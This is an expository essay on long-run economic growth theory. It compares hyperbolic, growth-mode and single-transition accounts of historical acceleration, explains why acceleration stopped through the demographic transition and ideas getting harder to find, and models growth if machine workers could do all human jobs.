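The tests so far concern the effect of population on technology. The other half of the loop is the Malthusian prediction that better technology should lead to more people, not richer people. Kremer assumed this, while Ashraf and Galor tested it by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They used the time since a country's people took up farming as a stand-in for its level of technology, after showing that peoples who farmed earlier were also ahead in communications, transport and industry.

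Among the 147 countries with data for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a population about 1.1% denser, after adjusting for geography and land quality. Income estimates exist for only 31 of these countries. Among those 31, a 1% longer history of farming was associated with a 1.34% denser population but only 0.16% more income per person, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. More productive land was also associated with denser populations, but not clearly with higher incomes. The results for the years 1 and 1000 are similar.

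With only 31 countries in the sample, the true effect on income could be as high as about 0.4%, so the study can't show that better technology left incomes unchanged. But even an effect that large would be less than a third of the effect on population density. The evidence for the Malthusian half of the model is reasonably good if the population and income estimates are sound.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

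Kremer relied on McEvedy and Jones for population figures, as did Ashraf and Galor. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) argues that most of McEvedy and Jones's country figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. Even for England and Wales, where parish records allow good estimates, McEvedy and Jones have the population growing by 0.26% a year in 1650–1700, while later research found a slight decline.

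Guinnane describes how McEvedy and Jones filled the gaps. They worked backwards from the first census, often using round percentages. Where they had no evidence for one country, they borrowed the growth of another, so Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date before 1900. They also judged how many people a given type of economy could support. This last method is a serious problem for Ashraf and Galor's test. If McEvedy and Jones assumed that technologically advanced countries were densely populated, their figures would show a link between technology and density even if none existed.

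Random errors are less of a problem for Kremer's test, and would even bias it against the model. Suppose a population rose from 100 to 110 million, but the historian recorded the first figure as 90 million. Growth would then appear to be 22% instead of 10%. The error makes a smaller population seem to grow faster, whereas the model predicts that smaller populations grow more slowly.

Errors that come from the historians' expectations could favour the model or count against it. McEvedy and Jones preferred a low figure for AD 1 partly because it fitted an "exponentially rising curve". Smoothing the data towards constant percentage growth should hide any acceleration, which again works against Kremer, but in this case the low figure helps the model. McEvedy and Jones put the population at 170 million in AD 1, while the midpoint of Durand's range is 300 million. Durand's figure for the year 1000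 is 310 million, so on his estimates the population hardly grew in that time, although the fitted line implies growth of about 0.16% a year.

The similar slopes from other data sets are also less reassuring than they seem. McEvedy and Jones drew on Clark and Durand, so their estimates are not independent. Deevey puts the population in 4000 BC at 86.5 million, while McEvedy and Jones put it at 7 million. The two slopes are still almost identical, at 0.522 and 0.524, because modern growth determines the slope and the ancient estimates have almost no effect on it.

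The broad acceleration in population growth holds even if the early estimates are very inaccurate. In Kremer's series, growth averaged less than 0.001% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to AD 1, and 0.073% from AD 1 to 1600, before reaching 2% in the 1960s. If the population in 10,000 BC was up to ten times larger or smaller than the estimated 4 million, growth over the next ten thousand years still averaged between 0.014% and 0.061% a year, far above the Stone Age rate and far below the modern one.

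The acceleration between those two extremes is much less certain. If Durand's estimate of 300 million replaces the figure for AD 1, growth averages 0.043% a year in the ten thousand years before that date and 0.037% in the sixteen centuries after it. On those numbers, growth did not speed up between the two periods, although the population was many times larger in the second.

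## Did growth accelerate smoothly or in a few jumps?

Researchers disagree about how growth sped up because the figures between the Stone Age and modern times are so uncertain. Roodman fits a single hyperbolic process, with random shocks, to the whole record. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides it into a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the older data can't support a smooth curve and that the modern acceleration may have been a single event. There is more reason to expect further acceleration if growth has been speeding up for ten thousand years than if it sped up in a single event, which may never recur.

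### Adding chance to the growth equation

Roodman works mainly with gross world product (GWP) because, he argues, output reflects the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 prices. Income per person rises only to $453 by the year 1000, so the early part of the series mostly tracks population and shares the weaknesses of the population series Kremer used.

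The model adds two terms to the growth equation:

dY = (s · Y^(1+B) + δ · Y) dt + σ · Y^(1+B/2) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth from before. The second allows for steady decay, such as lost knowledge, when δ is negative. In the third, dW is a random step up or down in each instant, and σ sets their typical size.

Shocks have lasting effects in this model. If an epidemic cuts output by 10% and B is 0.55, the growth rate also falls by nearly 6%, so the economy grows more slowly from a lower level. An early invention has the opposite effect. When Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BC, output in one became infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it was still finite in AD 5000.

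Kremer's regressions treat the error in each period as a separate addition, ignoring that it carries forward into later periods. Roodman compared the two methods on simulated histories with a known B of 0.55. Estimates of B from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the newer one.

The table gives the main results for the real data. The last column is the year by which half of the simulated histories starting from 2019 have become infinite, with standard errors in brackets.

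| Data | B | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BC, by decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) |
| GWP since 10,000 BC, annual after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 (14) |
| GWP since 1 million BC, by decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 (7) |
| GWP since 1 million BC, annual after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 (9) |
| Population since 10,000 BC | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) |
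| GWP per person since 10,000 BC | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) |

With B at 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%. Roodman prefers one figure per decade because recessions and recoveries in annual data can hide a long-term tendency to accelerate. He starts in 10,000 BC because the earlier figures are especially speculative and because growth probably worked differently before people had language. When he fits the model to all the data since 1 million BC, 98% of its histories that start then never take off.

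Errors in the ancient figures have little effect on the projected date of the singularity. When Roodman multiplied the earliest values by 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, the median date moved from 2047 to 2043. Dividing them instead moved it to 2050. Recent data matter more, since leaving out the nineteen years after 2000 moves the median date to 2031.

### Where the smooth curve fits badly

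Recorded gross world product mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC. This test is easier to pass than it sounds, because growth takes off thousands of years apart in different simulations, and Roodman had already fitted the equation used for them to the same record.

In a stricter test, Roodman fitted the model only to the data before each date and then simulated the next step. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. The four values since 1990 were all at low percentiles. If the model were right, high and low percentiles would be mixed at random, and even in the preferred fit the chance of such a strong pattern would be 0.7%.

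For each period, the next table compares the average growth recorded with the growth rate that the preferred estimates imply, given GWP at the start of the period.

| Period | Growth from the equation | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|
| AD 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
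| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Growth rose far above the curve during industrialisation and has been below it since about 1990. At 2019's level of output, the equation gives growth of 7.1% a year, about twice the rate of the 2010s. The forecast of 2047 therefore assumes that growth will return to the curve rather than continue its recent trend.

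The random term also seems too large for the modern economy. Roodman chose its form because it makes the equation solvable, and warns that this may misstate how random history is. At 2019's level of output, the term implies that annual growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Actual growth has been between −1% and just over 7% every year since 1950. With so much noise in the model, three decades of slow growth look like mild bad luck, but they may be evidence that the equation no longer holds.

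The results for income per person are absurd, because income becomes infinite by about 6800 BC in the median history from 10,000 BC. Actual incomes were nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose quickly. It is hard to produce both the long flat period and the fast rise with a one-variable equation, because it leaves out the Malthusian link between income and population.

### A sequence of growth modes

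Hanson starts from the fact that historians usually describe growth within particular periods as exponential. His data cover two million years and come mostly from the economist Brad De Long, though he uses different population estimates for prehistory. The simplest version of his model adds four quantities, each growing at its own constant rate.

An economy's growth rate can jump even if each of its sectors grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old sector worth 1,000 units doubles every 900 years and a new one worth 1 unit doubles every 15 years. The whole economy grows by 0.08% a year at first, 0.2% after 75 years, 2.2% after 150 years and 4.5% after 225 years, close to the new sector's own 4.6%. During the transition, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but then it levels off.

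| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, flexible version | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear meaning) | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The mode with a 58-year doubling time seems to be there only to make the Industrial Revolution gradual enough, so Hanson prefers a more flexible version that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). If a is 1, this is ordinary addition. Higher values make the transition sharper, and values near 0 make it more gradual. In the best fit, a is 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. This makes sense if farmers and foragers competed for the same land, while better farming freed workers for industry and industry gave farmers better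 tools.

Both versions follow the data closely, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve. But each has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbolic curve has only two or three.

Recent growth has been too slow for the flexible version, Hanson's preferred model, as well as for Roodman's. When two modes are equal in size, as farming and industry should have been in 2020, the economy grows at the average of their two rates, here about 5.5% a year. Growth in the 2010s was only a little over 4%, even including the roughly 0.7 points that De Long's series adds to modern growth for better and more varied goods.

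Hanson then estimates how fast output would double in a further mode if it resembled the earlier ones. In the flexible version, farming doubled output about 250 times as fast as foraging, and industry is about 140 times as fast as farming. A similar speed-up would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simple sum gives a range of 18 days to four years, because its steps are less regular. Hanson (1998), an early announcement in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, put the doubling time between one month and four years.

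The date of the next growth mode is no more certain. If each mode enlarges the economy by a similar factor before the next takes over, the simple sum puts the next transition in 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode supplies the factor. The flexible version puts it in 1976 or 1996, both of which passed without a new mode. Counting only growth in the dominant mode moves those two dates to 2067 and 2075.

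Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that world output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The flexible version predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the industrial transition to 2060. These results support using growth modes to project a transition already under way, but they don't show that the modes can predict a new one. The evidence for a new transition is two past transitions and a comparison with the growth of animal brains. In the abstract of the paper's later version, Hanson appropriately claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

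### One recent event?

Garfinkel disputes the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century. He agrees that it rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that doesn't distinguish the theories, because all of them are meant to explain it. A series with no growth before 1700 and a constant 2% afterwards would also give a positive scale exponent, so only the earlier data can show whether growth was already accelerating.

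Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population estimates from 10,000 BC, adding one date at a time. The exponent was not significantly above 0 until about 1750, although it was significantly below 1. With data up to 1700, its confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. Giving more weight to longer periods made the exponent significantly positive for most of the record, but this depended mainly on the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without that period, the exponent was again not significantly positive until around the Industrial Revolution.

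He gives these results little weight because, by his account, Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Radiocarbon dates provide partly independent evidence of past population. Archaeologists count remains such as charcoal and human bones from each period, correct for remains that have decayed, and use the count as a guide to population. In most of the regional graphs that Garfinkel examined, population surges within a few thousand years and then levels off or declines. Researchers often attribute the surge to the start of intensive farming. Population grew about as fast during these surges as in the usual estimates for AD 1–1500, which suggests jumps more than steady acceleration.

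This evidence is also weak. Garfinkel read the results from published graphs and did no statistical analysis. He sees about a one-in-three chance that the dates are nearly useless for this question. People who change how they live also leave different remains, so a surge in deposits may not reflect a surge in population. And if researchers date intensive farming by the surge itself, the apparent match between the two is circular.

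Garfinkel leans towards a single transition mainly for other reasons. The key inventions of the Industrial Revolution came disproportionately from Britain, while China had perhaps thirty times as many people but made little technical progress. Among countries today, institutions can matter far more than population size, as North and South Korea show. Before fossil fuels, people also got nearly all their energy from plants, as food, animal feed or firewood, which limited how much each worker could produce.

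The economic historian Robert Allen offers one account of how the change could have started. Trade raised wages in England, where coal was unusually cheap, so it was profitable to invent machines that used coal to save labour. The high wages and growing trade also spread literacy and numeracy. Once this had begun, innovation could sustain itself and spread to other countries.

### The argument over what counts as a good fit

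Roodman and Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, challenged much of this in the discussion below Garfinkel's essay. Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 leads to a singularity and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Garfinkel accepted this objection, which considerably weakens his statistical result. His interval of −0.2 to 0.5 rules out a growth rate strictly proportional to size (B = 1) but extends almost to Roodman's estimate. The early data are therefore nearly as compatible with Roodman's curve as with no acceleration.

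Roodman also argued that we can't judge which curve fits better without specifying how the errors should behave. If any gap between curve and data counts as noise, then any curve fits world history, even the outline of the Manhattan skyline. A proper test specifies how large the errors should be and checks that successive errors don't tend to fall on the same side of the curve. Roodman's own model fails the second check, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes. Hanson reports average errors but no comparable test, so his closer fit doesn't settle the question.

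Christiano added that a model with more adjustable numbers should have to fit the data much better. Even if "three exponentials" is as plausible as "one hyperbola" in general, it covers many more possible histories, so any particular set of three rates and two dates is less likely in advance. He also considered three exponentials a terrible fit to the period after 1500, when growth kept rising for centuries. Garfinkel replied that a transition spreading unevenly across the world needn't look like a sum of exponentials. This is reasonable, but it makes the single-transition view harder to refute, and Garfinkel conceded that the view is relatively vague.

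Christiano tests for acceleration by comparing growth over long periods. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. In Roodman's series, output grew only about fiftyfold over those ten thousand years, so growth must have sped up. But Christiano agrees that the AD 1 figure could be far too low. A higher figure, such as Durand's, would remove most of this evidence.

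Christiano and Garfinkel still disagree about how much this period matters. Christiano wants to know how often growth accelerates. He measures time in doublings of the economy, because he thinks the chance of a significant acceleration should depend on how much has changed. GWP doubled a little over seven times between 10,000 BC and 1500 and about eight times between 1500 and 2019, so by that measure the last five centuries contain as much evidence as the 115 centuries before them. Garfinkel is testing what caused the Industrial Revolution, so his main regression treats each observation equally and stops before most of the recent doublings. Each choice suits its purpose, but Garfinkel's results are less directly relevant to forecasts than to Kremer's theory.

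Christiano and Garfinkel also read the history of China differently. Its population more than doubled in the eighteenth century, which Christiano initially took as a possible sign of acceleration. Garfinkel attributes the increase largely to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land unsuited to rice or wheat, and cites historians who see little innovation in the period. Christiano accepted that the surge was probably temporary but thought China might well have industrialised within another 500 or 1,000 years. If luck can move events by centuries, as the smooth theory allows, it is unsurprising that Britain industrialised a century or two earlier. But the theory fits Britain's lead only because it predicts so little about when and where such events happen.

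The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that any single improvement eventually stops adding to growth, as tractors do once every farm has one. Many such improvements in quick succession look like continuous growth, and gaps between them look like stagnation. An improvement also has a visible effect on total output only if it affects a large sector, so a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would have barely raised output in a mostly agricultural economy. Innovation could therefore have accelerated more smoothly than output did.

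### What each reading allows as a forecast

The errors in Roodman's model are too systematic to justify its prediction that explosive growth this century is almost certain. Roodman himself favours a more defensible approach, which is to give the model some weight alongside a conventional forecast of 2–3% growth. Even a small weight makes extreme outcomes much more likely than they are under the conventional forecast alone, though the historical data can't determine how much weight to give the model.

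If growth came in jumps, another could follow. Roodman notes that Hanson's sequence also leads to a singularity if continued far enough, since each growth mode would be shorter than the last. Hanson expects physical limits to prevent this. Even if output doubled every two years, far slower than his main estimate for the next mode, it would increase a million-fold in forty years.

Garfinkel thinks that two past jumps in the growth rate should put the chance of at least one more at some point in the future, however distant, above 50%, depending on one's starting assumptions. But if the last jump came from a limited stock of transformative inventions that people have now mostly made, growth could instead slow towards zero.

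Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* argues that a sound replacement for Roodman's extrapolation would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. That argument relies on Hanson's rough regularities holding for a third transition. The note makes a stronger case for a more modest claim, that a century or two of steady growth in the richest countries is weak evidence that growth rates can't change again, because they have changed greatly before, whether smoothly or in steps. A forecaster would need to know what could cause the next change to say when it might come.

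## Why did the acceleration stop?

Growth stopped accelerating earlier in the United States than in the world as a whole. US income per person has grown at a fairly stable rate of about 2% a year for the past 150 years (Jones 2022, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*). Partly because poorer countries were catching up, world growth kept rising until the 1960s, when population growth peaked. World income per person grew by 0.17% a year between 1750 and 1850 and by 0.88% a year over the next century, according to figures in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999). It grew by 3.1% a year in the 1960s, then slowed to 1.3% by the 1980s.

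The leading explanation has two parts. As people became richer, they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to extra people. Further improvements in technology also took more and more research, so a growing number of researchers was only enough to keep technology improving at a steady rate.

### Richer people, fewer children

In what demographers call the demographic transition, death rates fall first while birth rates stay high, so the population grows faster. Birth rates then fall as families become smaller, and population growth slows.

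In Jones's 1999 model, people divide their time between paid work and raising children. At very low wages, most of their pay goes on survival, so a rise in pay lets them afford more children. At high wages, survival costs relatively little, but each hour spent on children costs more in lost pay, so people have fewer. Jones fitted the model to a handful of data points, and the fitted curves give these annual rates:

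| Consumption per person (1990 dollars) | Births | Deaths | Population growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5.1% | 5.1% | about 0 |
| 950 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| 2,800 | 3.5% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 4,500 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 20,000 | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The data behind the top and bottom rows are partly guesses, so the table illustrates the theory more than it tests it.

Other economists give different reasons for the fall in births. In one model by Oded Galor and David Weil, parents choose to have fewer children and invest more in each. Kremer cites another of their models, in which women's time becomes relatively more valuable, and also mentions longer education and changes in how money passes between generations. These theories differ on why families shrank, but in all of them the loop breaks because more output now makes people richer instead of more numerous.

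Davidson dates the start of the fertility decline in developed countries to about 1880, shortly before growth in the richest economies levelled off. The timing roughly fits, and Kremer's model allows technology to keep accelerating for a while after population growth peaks, because earlier population growth has delayed effects.

Jones's theory helps explain why population growth should eventually slow, but his simulation doesn't reproduce the date or size of the slowdown. In the simulation, population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years later than it actually did, and the world's population levels off at more than 25 billion. If φ (the effect of past discoveries on new ones) is 0 instead of the 0.5 that Jones prefers, the population exceeds 250 billion.

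### Why research has to keep growing

The demographic transition explains why the feedback ended, but not why growth then stayed close to 2%. Economists often explain that with semi-endogenous growth theory. "Endogenous" means that technology comes from research within the model, and "semi" means that technology's long-run growth depends on something outside the model, usually population growth.

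The result follows from the idea production function. Dividing that equation by the level of technology gives

growth rate of A = θ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, the bottom of the fraction grows as technology improves. The growth rate can stay constant only if the top grows equally fast, which requires

growth rate of A = λ/(1 − φ) · growth rate of R

If λ is 1 and φ is −2, the ratio λ/(1 − φ) is one third. Research effort must then grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1%.

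In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether research has become less productive by comparing research effort with the resulting growth, both for the whole US economy and for particular technologies. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew steadily by about 35% a year for decades, but doubling it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation* quotes their estimate that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

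Research effort did grow fast enough, but mostly because a larger share of people became researchers. In his 2022 review, Jones roughly divides the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s as follows:

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| More education | 0.5 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
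| More people in paid work | 0.2 |

The split between population growth and the larger research share assumes that λ/(1 − φ) is one third, and the figure for better use of talent is little more than a guess. But every source of growth except population growth is limited. The share of people doing research can't exceed 100%, and people can't spend their whole lives at school. If Jones is right, most of the growth in this apparently steady period came from changes that can't continue forever.

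How quickly growth would slow depends heavily on φ. Suppose technology is growing at 2% a year, but research effort is growing only fast enough to sustain 1%. If φ is −2, growth falls halfway, to 1.5%, in 14 years. If φ is 0.8, roughly the estimate for computer chips, the same fall takes 203 years.

### One condition for both eras

The same equations can describe both the accelerating growth of the past and the steady growth of today. As in Kremer's model, growth accelerates when a 1% improvement in technology raises research effort by more than the next 1% improvement requires. To cover economies with machines as well, the condition below assumes that each input earns a constant share of income and that research effort grows in proportion to all the inputs that can be accumulated.

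If fixed inputs earn a share f of income, a 1% improvement raises output and the accumulable inputs by 1/f per cent, because the extra output pays for more inputs, which raise output again. The next improvement requires (1 − φ)/λ per cent more research, so the condition is

λ/(1 − φ) > f

Jones describes a similar condition as a race between technical progress and the diminishing returns that come from a fixed supply of land.

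With λ = 1 and φ = −2, each 1% improvement requires 3% more research than the one before:

| Fixed input | Fixed share (f) | Rise in research effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, low estimate | 0.1 | 10% | growth accelerates |
| Land, high estimate | 1/3 | 3% | borderline, steady growth |
| Human labour | 0.6 | 1.7% | no acceleration |

In the last row, the workforce can still grow for reasons other than higher output, and then growth can continue at a steady rate.

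This row generously assumes that research effort keeps up with output even though the number of people does not. Davidson also considers a stricter version where capital supplies only 40% of the inputs to research, as it does in the rest of the economy. Research effort then rises by about 0.7% instead of 1.7%, while the required rise is still 3%. On these estimates, the modern economy is far from accelerating by itself.

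Davidson concludes that the demographic transition, not a change in the difficulty of finding ideas, ended the acceleration. In the models he examines, growth accelerates if and only if population responds to output, whether φ is 0.5 or −2. His conclusion is persuasive if land earned well under a third of income, but at a third, either explanation could be right. Falling research productivity is still needed to explain why growth then stayed steady while the number of researchers rose.

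### How much depends on the estimates

The ratio λ/(1 − φ) varies enormously between estimates. The table compares several, taking λ as 1 for the individual technologies.

| Estimate | λ | φ | λ/(1 − φ) | Accelerates with land fixed (f = 1/3)? | Accelerates with labour fixed (f = 0.6)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer, history and modern growth | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2 | yes | yes |
| Jones, simulation from 25,000 BC | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | yes |
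| Modern research, no duplication | 1 | −2 | 0.33 | borderline | no |
| Modern research, some duplication | 0.75 | −1 | 0.38 | barely | no |
| Computer chips | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Corn and soybeans | 1 | −5 to −6 | 0.14–0.17 | no | no |

If land earned only a tenth of income, every row would imply past acceleration. The figures for chips and crops show how much technologies differ, but neither is a sensible value for a whole economy.

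If the two historical estimates still held and research effort grew in line with output, growth would be accelerating now, but it isn't. One possible explanation is that research depends mainly on people, as it does in Kremer's and Jones's own models. In those models, growth can't keep accelerating after the demographic transition as long as φ is below 1. Another possible explanation is that φ has fallen. Davidson notes that Roodman's method gives a φ of 0.2 for data since 10,000 BC but −1.3 for data since AD 1000. The higher value may partly reflect one-off improvements in institutions.

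Kremer and Jones both chose their historical values by checking what their models implied, and neither measured his estimate directly. Kremer picked values that made his model fit. Jones picked a φ of 0.5 partly because higher values implied that people in 5000 BC devoted as much as 5% of output to rewarding inventors, a level the model doesn't reach again until the twentieth century.

Jones's simulation also gives population a smaller role than the basic theory does. The annual number of new ideas rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Population growth contributes a factor of 108 and accumulated knowledge a factor of about 4. The remaining factor of 245 comes from better rewards for inventors, through things such as patents and secure property. But Jones chose the size of these rewards to make the model match the population data exactly, so the factor of 245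 also reflects anything the model leaves out.

Modern estimates of research productivity also have problems. Jones suspects that official figures miss much research, such as the work of starting a new kind of business. If the uncounted work grew more slowly than the counted work, research productivity has fallen less than it seems.

### Are ideas really harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer how hard ideas are to find from output measures such as productivity growth and crop yields, so anything else that holds productivity back can look like ideas getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) use patents to measure ideas separately from productivity. They match the patents to records of all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

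Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose over the period, as did patents weighted by how often other firms cited them and breakthrough patents per dollar. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8% more by the 2010s. Earlier researchers had found declining patents per researcher, but Fort and colleagues find such a decline only among companies listed on the stock market. Growth in a firm's patents was also associated with growth in its sales per worker, and this link did not weaken over the period.

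The decline was in the growth that remained after accounting for patents. Fort and colleagues mention regulation and market structure among the factors that could affect this remaining growth, but do not identify a cause.

This seriously challenges the estimate of −2 but doesn't yet replace it. Patents cover only some ideas, and other kinds may have become harder to find. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that the unexplained slowdown could mean firms now gain less from one another's ideas. Since φ is meant to measure how much past discoveries help new ones across the whole economy, part of the effect it measures could lie in that slowdown. A φ higher than −2 would make past acceleration easier to explain, but the lack of acceleration today harder to explain.

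They also cite work by Ekerdt and Wu on who becomes a researcher. As research expands, it draws in people who are less suited to it, so the average researcher produces less even if ideas are no harder to find. In that account, the decline in output per researcher is temporary.

### Why steady growth is hard to explain

Roodman objects that growth theory explains acceleration more easily than constant growth. Growth speeds up if a feedback loop is stronger than some threshold and fades if it is weaker. It stays constant only if the loop is exactly at the threshold, which economists call a knife-edge condition. Romer's model, for example, gives steady growth with a fixed number of researchers only if φ is exactly 1. Davidson cites a proof by the economist Jakub Growiec that a wide class of growth models needs some condition of this kind.

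Semi-endogenous models work for any φ below 1, but they need population to grow at a constant percentage rate. In his 2022 review, Jones defends this assumption by pointing out that people, like cells, reproduce in proportion to their numbers. That is a good reason to expect exponential growth while birth and death rates are constant, but it doesn't explain why those rates should be constant, and in practice they have changed.

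Some economists instead keep φ at 1 for each product and let the number of products grow. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product improves no faster than before. This would explain why more research has not brought faster growth. Bloom and colleagues designed their study partly to test this idea. They found that research productivity fell within single technologies, which counts against it.

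A 2020 model by Pietro Peretto produces steady growth without a knife-edge condition. Research has increasing returns, but new firms enter the market and spread the research more thinly, at just the rate that keeps growth constant. Davidson points out that, strangely, the number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would make output infinite at a finite date. He still thinks the model suggests that some kind of market pressure could hold growth steady.

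Davidson gives semi-endogenous theory about a 75% chance of being the right explanation for the recent period. The theory predicts that the steady growth of the last 150 years will slow, because population growth is slowing and the other sources of growth in Jones's accounting have limits.

### What if the population shrinks?

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) considers a future in which population falls instead of levelling off. In the 2019 UN figures it uses, women have about 1.7 children on average in high-income countries and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Keeping the population constant takes slightly more than two.

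A constant population keeps finding new ideas, so incomes can rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If the population shrinks at a steady percentage rate, incomes eventually level off. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

A population that shrinks by 1% a year forever will supply, in total, only as many person-years of effort as today's population would in a century. When λ is 1, it can therefore never discover more than today's population would in that century.

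The next table shows the total rise in income per person, calculated from Jones's equations with λ = 1, φ = −2 and starting income growth of 1% a year.

| Years from now | Population grows 1% a year | Population constant | Population shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 43% | 36% | 30% |
| 100 | 83% | 59% | 43% |
| 200 | 172% | 91% | 53% |
| 500 | 662% | 152% | 58% |

A shrinking population makes little difference over the first fifty years but a very large one over five hundred. In this example, the ceiling on income is 59% above today's level. Jones, allowing for duplicated research, estimates 60% to 90%. If ideas do not get harder to find (φ = 1), the ceiling rises to 170% above today's income, but growth still stops.

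In another version, families choose how many children to have. Jones finds that if a society waits too long before encouraging births, even the best possible policy can leave its population shrinking.

These results depend on fertility staying low for centuries, which nobody can forecast, and on the number of researchers falling along with the population. The number of researchers need not fall for a time, because there may be untapped talent. Jones suggests in his review that many potential inventors in China and India, and many women everywhere, have never had the chance to do research. But the supply of such people is finite. Jones also suggests that machines could replace people in research, in which case the number of minds doing research would no longer depend on the number of births.

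## What if machines could do all human work but were no cleverer than people?

The population loop broke because richer people stopped having more children. A richer economy can always build more machines, so machines that did human work could restart the loop. The simplest version holds technology fixed. Machines can do every job, including physical ones, about as well as an ordinary worker, but nobody discovers anything new, so the economy can only make more of what it already has.

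### When workers become a kind of capital

A common production function for a modern economy is

Y = A · K^0.4 · L^0.6

where K is capital (such as buildings and equipment), L is the number of workers, and the exponents are roughly the shares of income that go to each. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds 32%. Eventually all investment goes on replacing what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves.

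Better tools don't remove this limit, because someone still has to use them. A machine that does a worker's whole job is different, since it adds to L. If investment doubles both the equipment and the workforce, output doubles too. Output is then proportional to total capital, including the machine workers:

Y = a · K

growth rate = s · a − d

Here a is the yearly output per dollar of capital, s the share of output that people reinvest, and d the share of capital that wears out each year. Economists call this an AK model. The growth rate doesn't depend on the size of the economy, so the scale exponent B is 0 and growth is exponential.

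The growth rate depends on what a machine worker costs. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and $29 trillion of yearly output, or $424,000 of capital per worker and 41 cents of output per dollar of capital. If a machine worker costs $140,000, output is highest when 60% of capital goes into machine workers and 40% into everything else. Each machine worker then has much less equipment than an American worker has today, but a dollar of capital still yields 41 cents of output. The United States invests about 18% of its output. If that share stays the same and 5% of capital wears out each year, growth is 0.18 × 0.41 − 0.05, or 2.4% a year.

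Full automation at that price would therefore leave growth about where it is now. Cheaper machine workers raise it:

| Cost of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $0.19 | no lasting growth |
| $140,000 | $0.41 | 2.4% |
| $50,000 | $0.76 | 8.7% |
| $15,000 | $1.57 | 23% |
| $5,000 | $3.04 | 50% |

A similar calculation in *Explosive growth from AI automation* gives growth of 30% if a machine worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves 20% of its output. If it saved 40%, a machine worker could cost about $40,000 and growth would still reach 30%. The $15,000 is the price of enough computer hardware to match one estimate of the human brain's processing power. The result is much less certain than the formula, because that price doesn't include a robot body and plausible estimates of the brain's processing power differ by a factor of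 ten thousand.

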